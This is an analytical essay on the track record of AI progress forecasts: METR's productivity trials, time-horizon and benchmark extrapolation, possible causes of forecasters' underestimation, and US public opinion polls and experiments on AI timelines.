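In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't specify whose code. If he meant code at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of it, his forecast was too early by months rather than years, but if he meant all software, it was much too fast. In February 2026, a month before the second deadline, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote only about 4% of the changes that programmers submit to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to METR (2026). Other AI products would have had to write more than twenty times as much for AI's share to reach 90%.

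In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

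OpenAI set and defined this goal and judged whether it had been met, so the success is weaker evidence than a benchmark score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern who failed at about two-thirds of such tasks would be of limited use, although a cheap one who could make many attempts at once might still be worth having.

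Anthropic forecast extremely powerful AI by early 2027, which is now months away. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished the prediction were more precise and included milestones along the way. Without those, nobody could check whether the forecast was on track, and Greenblatt had to work out for himself what would count as success.

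Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months in which AI improved unusually fast. Musk's forecasts of driverless taxis show how far off the same optimism can be when progress is slower. If leaders always predict early dates, how perceptive they look will depend on the pace of progress, even when they know no more than before.

### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

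The best-measured overestimate comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at METR. The researchers recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed for each one.

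Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI.

The estimate is imprecise because so few people took part. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown could have been trivial, but all three predictions are far outside that range. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They stress that the result applies to experienced people working on code they know well, under strict quality standards, with the AI tools of early 2025.

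Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They were judging their own work, and months of experience had barely changed their estimate. The outside experts had good reason to expect a gain, since earlier studies had reported improvements of 14% to 65%. But those studies used artificial tasks, or counted things like lines of code, which AI can increase without making anyone more productive.

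METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, and this time the results suggested that AI sped them up. The ten who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI (range: 38% faster to 9% slower), and the newcomers were 4% faster (range: 15% faster to 9% slower). METR thinks both figures are probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% held back tasks they weren't willing to do without it. The experiment therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

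So the experts of 2025 may have been early rather than wrong, but nobody has good measurements of how early. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, METR (2026) asked how much more value they were creating with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much. Programmers in the 2025 trial had overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the surveyed workers exaggerated by the same factor, the true medians would range from a slight loss to a gain of about a third. The factor may not have stayed the same, and value isn't the same as speed, but the range shows that self-reports are weak evidence of how much AI helps.

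### Task lengths inside the companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the best-known forecasts expect AI to advance too quickly at AI research itself. Forecasters often extend METR's time horizons into the future, or estimate them from a model's general capability score. Naam compares the results with data that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on capability scores were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and those in the original *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long.

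Part of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Even if the full factor of ten applied, a three- or fourfold gap would remain, which is about a year of growth at the 2019 to 2025 pace. Naam acknowledges that steady exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap. His more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's models can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

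OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% of those, and 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least the historical pace. An 80% threshold is hard to meet in a messy workplace, because if one task in ten fails due to a vague request or a broken tool, half of the allowed failures are used up however capable the model is. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so some of the improvement may come from their learning what the agents are good at.

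Others had warned about the same gap. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had itself described between its tasks and real work, including that a computer can score every task and that hardly any tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake. METR (2026) had also cautioned in January that horizons vary widely between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer than for software and research, and about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

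The best evidence on the other side comes from Greenblatt at Redwood Research, who describes AI completing very large programming projects with only moderately sophisticated software around it. He limits his claim to tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and it is strongest for those that need no new ideas. This is compatible with Naam's figures, since AI can apparently do months of work when a test shows whether it has succeeded, yet fail at a twenty-minute job when a colleague has to judge the result. METR's November report on Anthropic has the same limit because, as Mother Jones points out, it measures the pace of progress by scores on well-specified tests. Neither side knows how much of AI research can be turned into tasks that a test can check.

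### Ability, use and politics

Since about 2020, forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve on tests, but their forecasts of its practical effects have more often been too fast. A company can run a new model on a benchmark the day it finishes training. Before the model can change how a hospital or a software project works, people have to trust it, check its output and reorganise their jobs around it. Forecasters who have just seen a score double can easily overlook those steps. LEAP's panelists seem to have overlooked them when they forecast how quickly the use of AI at work would grow.

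Revenue is the main exception, because even enthusiasts underestimated it. But revenue measures what customers pay rather than what they gain, and the programmers in METR's trial would have paid for a tool that was slowing them down. Sales can therefore grow faster than usefulness for a while, though customers who are losing money on AI should eventually notice. Forecasters also underestimated one danger. The survey's respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

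Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split between forecasts about technology and forecasts about politics. Kokotajlo's 2021 year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. It also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that changed people's political views, and an internet divided into ideological zones. Kokotajlo says he was largely wrong about the propaganda and the persuasion. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, China merges its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

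Nardo's explanation is that people forecast technology well by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and there is no such line for what voters or governments will do. The evidence is a handful of examples from one forecaster, and a different selection might show a better record. But nearly all the wrong forecasts predicted too much change, as one would expect from someone who judged the technology correctly and assumed that society would change as quickly. Kokotajlo's record earns him some deference on what AI will be able to do next year, but it is a poor reason to defer to him on whether the US and China will negotiate or how the public would react to an AI disaster.

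## Whether social influence explains the underestimation

Forecasters may have underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise because they copied one another. They could also have made the same error independently, by misjudging the same kind of growth or relying on the same history. Each explanation implies a different pattern of errors, and enough forecasts can now be compared with actual results to check for some of these patterns.

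| Explanation | What the forecasts should look like if it is right |
|---|---|
| Fast forecasts are embarrassing to state | Anonymous forecasts are faster than public ones |
| Anchoring on a visible median | People who see no median are less slow |
| Deference to slow-leaning sources | Followers repeat their source's particular mistake |
| Exponential growth bias | Too low on anything that grows exponentially, including computing power |
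| Reading scores on a straight line | Too low where scores start low, too high where they start high |
| Expecting a fast trend to revert | Close to the older trend, and worst just after progress speeds up |
| Base rates from slow-changing fields | Close to the pace at which people made progress without AI |
| Benchmarks built from tasks that AI fails | Too low on new benchmarks, but not on tests chosen for other reasons |

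The top three are social. The other five could apply to a person working alone.

### What people forecast in private

If researchers expected fast progress but found it embarrassing to say so, their anonymous forecasts should have been close to the truth. AI Impacts' researcher survey offers a partial test. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers write to each researcher individually, and the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents answer alone, and their forecasts are published without their names. In the December 2024 edition, their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium problems was still about 2054. The XPT's superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH in the tournament's first stage, when they forecast privately.

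These results count against pure conformity, in which people privately expect faster progress than they say publicly. They are weaker evidence against deference, because someone who has sincerely adopted a forecast of slow progress will give the same forecast in private. The survey invitation also links to earlier editions, so respondents could look up their colleagues' previous forecasts before giving their own.

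If embarrassment caused the underestimation, forecasters whose friends admire fast forecasts should have avoided it, and some did. Epoch AI reports that three-quarters of respondents to the online survey about 2025 gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Few people with such views would be embarrassed to predict rapid progress, and the group's benchmark forecasts were about right. But 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, so their forecasts may have been accurate because they knew more.

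The AI Futures team had even less reason to fear sounding extreme, since it was best known for a very fast scenario. Yet Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration that METR reported in November 2026 "very unexpected", and such a fear can hardly explain the team's underestimate. The size of that underestimate is uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by any pace between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one.

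Anchoring on other people's forecasts also fits the evidence poorly. The XPT's participants raised their forecasts for MATH after seeing and discussing one another's, so in that case social influence reduced the underestimation. On Hypermind, one participant suspected that the displayed current score had held forecasts down. That would also be anchoring, but on the score itself, and a participant who saw no one else's forecasts could have made the same mistake.

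Deference to sources that expect slow progress explains AGI dates better than it explains benchmark forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress could make the AGI dates of people who relied on her report too late, but the report was little help to a forecasting contestant predicting the next June's score on a mathematics test.

Academics may be another source of forecasts that lean towards slow progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that those in academia were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also work among colleagues who expect fast progress, so either their information or their peers could explain the difference.

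The large researcher survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier AI companies. Its organisers think this is because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey's median could therefore underestimate the pace of AI progress because of who was invited, even if no respondent deferred to anyone.

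Hypermind's contestants, the XPT's participants and LEAP's panelists forecast in different years, and mostly underestimated AI progress. Copying within each group can't explain why the groups made similar errors. They may have read the same forecasts of slow progress, but they may also have shared assumptions about growth that each person could have reached alone.

### Exponential growth bias

People who extrapolate by intuition badly underestimate exponential growth. In a 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed subjects a series of numbers that grew by a constant factor and asked them to continue it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the last, so the correct answer five steps later is about 22,000. Those subjects would have said less than 2,200. Explaining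 exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. In 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans made the same mistake about the spread of the coronavirus, but that a short instruction reduced the error.

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* applies this to AI. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles twice a year, it will grow about a millionfold in a decade, which few people would guess from this year's systems. The bias probably affects how the public and casual commentators imagine the future of AI.

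Underrating exponential growth is a weaker explanation of the forecasts that researchers have scored. In the Metaculus tournament that began in 2019, forecasters overestimated growth in computing power, the best-known exponential trend in the field. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the AI milestone forecasts from an older survey of researchers and found six that were too early and six that were too late, mostly by a small margin. If those researchers had always underrated exponential growth, their misses should all have been too late.

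The experiments tested unaided intuition, but many AI forecasters also work from charts with a logarithmic axis, on which exponential growth is a straight line. They can avoid the mistake seen in the experiments by extending that line with a ruler, though they could still choose the wrong trend to extend.

### Reading benchmark scores on a straight line

A benchmark score can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%. It usually follows an S-shaped curve instead, slow at first, steep in the middle and slow again near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In their model, a system with capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* gets the score

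*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *α* says how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. Rearranged, this becomes

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*).

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. If capability rises at a steady rate, so do the log-odds, but the percentage score does not. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, although their method did not require a linear trend.

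A score of 2% means one success for every 49 failures, and 4% means one for every 24. The rise from 2% to 4% therefore multiplies the odds by 49/24, or 2.04. At 10% there is one success for every nine failures, and multiplying those odds by 2.04 gives a score of 18.5%. So going from 2% to 4% is about the same step as going from 10% to 19%:

| Rise in score | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Size of step |
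|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | −3.89 | −3.18 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 19% | −2.20 | −1.45 | 0.75 |
| 10% to 12% | −2.20 | −1.99 | 0.20 |

Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points at each step will predict 18% after eight steps. If the odds double at each step instead, the scores will be about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72% and 84%. Todd had stopped making this mistake by the end of 2025. His forecasts became more accurate, though he had also stopped hedging towards the older, slower trend.

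Above the middle of the curve, the same mistake of extending a straight line makes people forecast progress that is too fast. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. A straight line through those two figures would reach 100% in 2029. Steady growth in the log-odds gives a little over 90% in 2030, within the 88% to 97% range that Mertens and colleagues project.

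The forecasts for 2025 partly fit this pattern. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which started high, and underestimated scores on OSWorld and Cybench, which started low. But these are only three benchmarks, and respondents gave other reasons for their optimism about SWE-bench.

But the mistake is too small to explain the biggest misses. Hypermind's first forecast for MATH implied that the odds would nearly double in a year, but they rose by a factor of 14. On FrontierMath, the odds roughly doubled during 2025, as the record went from 24% to 40%. A forecaster who read the scale correctly and expected the same growth in the odds in 2026 would have predicted about 58% by the end of that year, but the record was already 94% by September.

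LEAP's experts sometimes forecast slower progress than even a straight line would give. On the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, their median forecasts rose about seven points in the first year, from 7% to 14%, and then fewer than five points a year to reach 33% in 2030. Misreading the scale can't fully explain that pattern, so the experts must also have expected progress to slow down.

### Expecting the fast trend to bend

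LEAP's time-horizon forecast from spring 2026 is the clearest sign that forecasters relied on an old trend, because it matched the pace of 2019 to 2025. Todd had forecast a pace between the old trend and the newer, faster one because, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. He also gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration.

But the LEAP forecast has more than one possible explanation. Suppose the last doubling before the survey had taken four months. Extending that gain in a straight line would give about 3.1 hours by the end of December, close to the public's forecast of 3 and not far below the experts' 3.4. So someone who underestimated exponential growth could have given almost the same forecast as someone who expected progress to return to its earlier exponential trend. It might be possible to tell them apart by their written reasons, but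 not from the medians.

Expecting a slowdown was defensible. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had passed in June 2025. They argued that rapid gains from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, had hidden a plateau in the underlying models. They said that data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, and they did not claim to have shown that progress would stall.

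A curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The longest 50% horizon measured by January 2026 was about five hours, so the height at the steepest point, in June 2025, was presumably lower and the ceiling below ten hours. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, although the confidence interval began at 5.3. The plateau that Ge and colleagues described therefore probably didn't appear on schedule, but a forecaster could reasonably have given it some weight in 2025, because an acceleration with only a year of data behind it often turns out to be noise.

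Reversion explains the errors of 2025 and 2026 better than those of 2021 and 2022. The MATH record had stayed near 7% for a year before the result that surprised contestants, so they had no recent fast trend to distrust.

Other early errors came from missing information. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's answers with those in a later Epoch AI model of AI timelines. The most important differences were in how fast spending would grow, followed by how fast algorithms would improve. Epoch had used research that did not exist when the tournament closed in October 2022, so that part of the gap can be explained without herding or bias.

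### Base rates and hard tests

The evidence about forecasters' reasoning is unusually direct for the Millennium Prize Problems, because LEAP panelists with low forecasts cited how rarely people had solved one. Anyone can work out that rate alone, so experts, superforecasters and the public could have agreed without copying each other.

The assumption that AI would progress slowly in mathematics also predates LEAP. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents to the 2023 researcher survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem. They could have picked up this ranking from one another or from their training, or it may just have seemed obvious to them.

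Relying on the past worked well for forecasting employment and economic growth, and for the XPT's resolved questions overall. People who had learned from such questions to trust the past were using a good habit that failed for AI progress.

Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current AI fails, so scores on a new benchmark start on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially hard there, and that their own method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. So a careful analyst who uses the right curve can also underestimate how fast AI will progress.

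The low starting point can explain only part of the underestimation. It means that nearly all large surprises are upward, but a forecaster with a well-judged median should still be too low only half the time, and often slightly too high. The fixed-date forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low much more than half the time.

A better test would use tasks that nobody chose for their difficulty. The job tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* come from a US government catalogue of occupations, and AI improved at them steadily, with little sign of sudden jumps. If forecasters had predicted AI's success rates on these tasks in 2024 and been about right, that would suggest that benchmark selection causes much of the apparent bias. AI companies' revenue is a partial substitute because it wasn't chosen for being hard for AI, and forecasters underestimated it too.

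### How easily the wording moves a forecast

Social influence can only shift forecasts a long way if people hold them loosely, and the researcher surveys show that most do. In the 2023 survey, the organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents asked for the year by which it would be 50% likely put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast after ChatGPT.

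Asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a still larger gap, and the pattern has lasted through four editions. According to Portfolio, the dates for a 50% chance of full automation in the 2023 edition were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. In the December 2024 edition, they were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years.

The organisers don't know why the gap exists. Only the questions about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other version asked respondents first to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles.

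AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers to both questions. The median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If researchers were conforming to a known consensus, their answers should be closer together. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so most probably came up with a date on the spot.

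One result may reflect social influence. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Compared with 2016, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their minds most about the most widely discussed date. But a small change in the expected rate of progress moves a distant date much further than a near one, so this could have happened without any discussion.

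### An experiment that would separate the causes

We can't tell from the existing forecasts how much of the underestimation comes from social influence, because forecasters chose what to read and nobody recorded what they would have predicted without reading it. Even a personal habit, such as distrusting new trends, may have come from colleagues. Someone organising a new round of forecasts could learn much more by randomly choosing which participants see other people's forecasts.

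LEAP's panel of about 400 experts and superforecasters would be large enough to test this. Each member would first privately forecast questions that resolve within a year, such as the top score on a new benchmark. A random half would then see the panel's median, and everyone could revise their forecasts. The organisers would compare the two groups' final medians with each other and with the result. For example, suppose the final median is 40% in the group that saw the panel's median and 45% in the other group, and the actual score is 70%. Seeing the median would account for five of the 30 points by which the first group fell short, and the other 25 would need another explanation.

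This test would take less time than finding out whether hiding the median makes a platform more accurate, which requires many independent results. It compares people answering the same question, so a surprising model release affects both groups equally. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, 400 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six points between the groups' averages on a single question. Measuring how much each person changes their private forecast would make the test more sensitive. Showing that the effect usually makes forecasts too slow would still require questions from several years.

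The organisers could test other explanations at the same time. To measure the straight-line mistake, they could show half of each group past scores on an ordinary percentage axis and the other half the same scores in log-odds. They could also tell a random half that their forecasts would be published under their names. If that half forecast slower progress than the anonymous half, embarrassment would be a cause.

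The experiment would still miss deference from years earlier. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking about benchmarks that nobody has discussed in public. They could also show some panelists the real median forecast from a group that expects faster progress, such as AI company employees, and show others the median from a group that expects slower progress. If panelists moved towards whichever number they saw, the size of the shift would show how much the choice of source matters, but not whose forecasts had influenced them before.

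## What the public expects and whose word changes it

Whether the public expects slower or faster AI progress than experts do depends heavily on the question. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, panelists forecast when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. In LEAP's first three surveys, the public's median forecasts also implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons, and more progress in 21%.

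National polls can give the opposite impression. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults taken between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Of those polled, 49% expected "expert-level AI" within two years, and 49% expected "superhuman AI" within five. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but the pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives the wording. Expert-level AI meant a system that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish or managing a company's strategy for years. Such a system could presumably finish a day's programming, so about half of these respondents expected by late 2027 something harder than what LEAP's public expected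 in 2037.

The poll probably encouraged early dates. Before answering, respondents read that several well-known companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow it within months or even weeks. The possible answers were "already exists", 1–2 years, 3–5, 6–10, 11–20, more than 20, "never" and "not sure". Someone with no firm view who picks an answer near the middle of that list will name a date within about ten years. Bryson Gillette's write-up of the poll describes the timeline for superhuman AI as much longer than the one for expert-level AI, while the Future of Life Institute's write-up describes it as slightly longer.

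Other surveys show that forecasts depend heavily on the term used. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that US adults surveyed in 2023 gave median forecasts of two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Experts use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, so respondents were probably reacting to the words. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that many people in Sweden thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. That survey asked about computers and robots able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, which brings to mind plumbers and nurses as well as chatbots.

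The American public expected fast AI progress even before ChatGPT. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey in which 2,000 Americans gave a median 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. When the researchers combined the answers in the same way as for a 2016 survey of AI experts, the public gave even odds by 2026 and the experts by 2061, though the experts were given a stricter definition. By December 2024, AI researchers had moved to 2042, more than halfway to the public's old date. This shift is weak evidence that the public was well informed, because people with no idea tend to answer about 50%, and 2026 is nearly over without machines that can do most physical work.

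Many people may not have a settled forecast. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) describes a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults in October 2025. In that poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, but 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it, so at least 24% called both likely. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, and "somewhat likely" could mean even odds, but few people with a definite view of AI's future would choose both.

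Americans are more consistent about the pace of AI than about dates. In March 2026, a slight majority of respondents to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said AI was developing faster than they had expected. In an AP-NORC poll published that October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But "too fast" is a judgment about whether society can cope, so even someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2060 can think AI is developing too fast.

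### Why LEAP's public expects slower progress

Ignorance of current AI does not explain the public's 2037 forecast well. The public's forecast of the longest 80% time horizon in 2026 was close to the experts' and implied that the horizon would double from 1.5 hours to 3 in about eight months. For the horizon to reach eight hours only in 2037, growth would then have to slow to about one doubling every seven years.

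Exponential growth bias doesn't explain it either. Someone who expected a gain of 1.5 hours in eight months and extended it in a straight line would predict eight hours in 2029. The two medians may come from different people, and some panelists may have thought that an eight-hour task sounded about ten years away. The experts' medians also imply a slowdown, but a milder one, to a doubling roughly every three years.

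Low exposure to AI may matter more for the general population. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 21% of US adults and 34% of those aged 65 or over never used AI. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 86% of people who knew most about what AI can already do thought someone would develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those who knew least. Part of that difference may come from the test itself, because a person with a generally high opinion of AI will recognise more of its real abilities. Low exposure should affect LEAP's public panel less than most people, since many of its members are especially engaged people who took part in earlier forecasting research.

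Another possibility is that people distrust hype. The Future of Life Institute cites a Pew survey from April 2025 in which 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But a person can think a company is irresponsible and still believe its forecasts, and may be worried for that reason. Everyday experience could be a better reason for doubt. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters taken around the start of March 2026, 12% found AI very useful in their daily lives and 29% found it not at all useful. Even so, 53% expected AI to change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023.

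The XPT's public sample was far less accurate than its experts and superforecasters, so weaker general forecasting skill may also help explain the public's forecasts about AI. But many of the XPT's questions had nothing to do with AI, and low accuracy doesn't imply error in a particular direction. Weaker skill would better explain why public forecasts vary so much between surveys than why the public in LEAP consistently predicts slow progress.

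LEAP's public may also doubt how much AI will achieve, whenever it arrives. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. Experts expected 1.65 million if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. The public and superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but both groups expected a smaller difference than experts did. Since superforecasters shared the public's caution, it is weak evidence that the public is uninformed.

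Of these explanations for the conflict between the polls and LEAP, I find loosely held opinions the most convincing. I think limited familiarity also makes people lean towards expecting slow progress on technical questions. A pollster could test this cheaply by asking the same people the "expert-level AI" question and LEAP's eight-hour question in random order.

### Who people listen to

Respondents to the Bryson Gillette poll got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. For guidance on AI safety, they put more trust in university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits, and one in five trusted nobody. Editors and feeds therefore determine which of the researchers they trust most people hear from.

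The public trusts company leaders less, but people who knew least about AI's current abilities chose technology companies first when asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. By autumn 2026, some of those companies' leaders were calling for a slowdown. Their calls may have contributed to the 64% who say AI is moving too fast, but much of the worry came earlier. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one.

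The effect of open letters is just as hard to isolate. In 2023 many prominent people signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* finds that Americans expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably reached far more people than any letter did. There is hardly any direct evidence on the influence of friends and coworkers, though a colleague who has lost work to AI may well be more persuasive than a stranger's forecast.

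Using AI does not seem to reassure people. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) lists experience with tools such as ChatGPT, trust in science, and gender among the main correlates of concern about AI. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, and that views soured most among young adults. Young people also use AI more often. In Annenberg's summer survey, 37% of those under 30 had used it many times or almost every day, compared with 21% of those 65 and over. None of this shows that use causes concern, because young people may be worried for other reasons, such as having more of their careers ahead of them.

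Party cues may have begun to matter during 2026. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller party divide over AI than over climate science. In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues still described AI as an issue that had not strongly polarised rich democracies. In the Fox News poll that month, Republicans were somewhat more worried than the average voter that AI would eventually take control of humans (58% against 52%).

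Polls that autumn showed a different pattern. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 24% of Republicans. By then, President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

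The polls asked different questions of different samples, so they can't establish that Republicans followed Trump. Democrats may equally have moved away from him. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults in mid-September and found that views did not closely follow party. Half of Republicans also say AI is moving too fast, which is a large share for a party whose president opposes slowing it down.

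### Experiments with dates and warnings

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested directly whether a forecast changes minds. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and gave its arrival as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the three outcomes came out as follows:

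- **Expected dates:** People who read about AI's rapid development predicted automation somewhat sooner, but an earlier date in the text did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses.
- **Worry:** Reading any of the forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment modestly. Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect.
- **Policy support:** Views on retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation did not change.

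Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, people discount alarming forecasts from experts, and campaigners who cite an earlier date may add urgency but lose as much in credibility. But one significant result among three may be luck, since the 2060 group may not have differed significantly from the other two. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), research on other risks has also found that making a danger feel closer does not necessarily raise support for policies against it.

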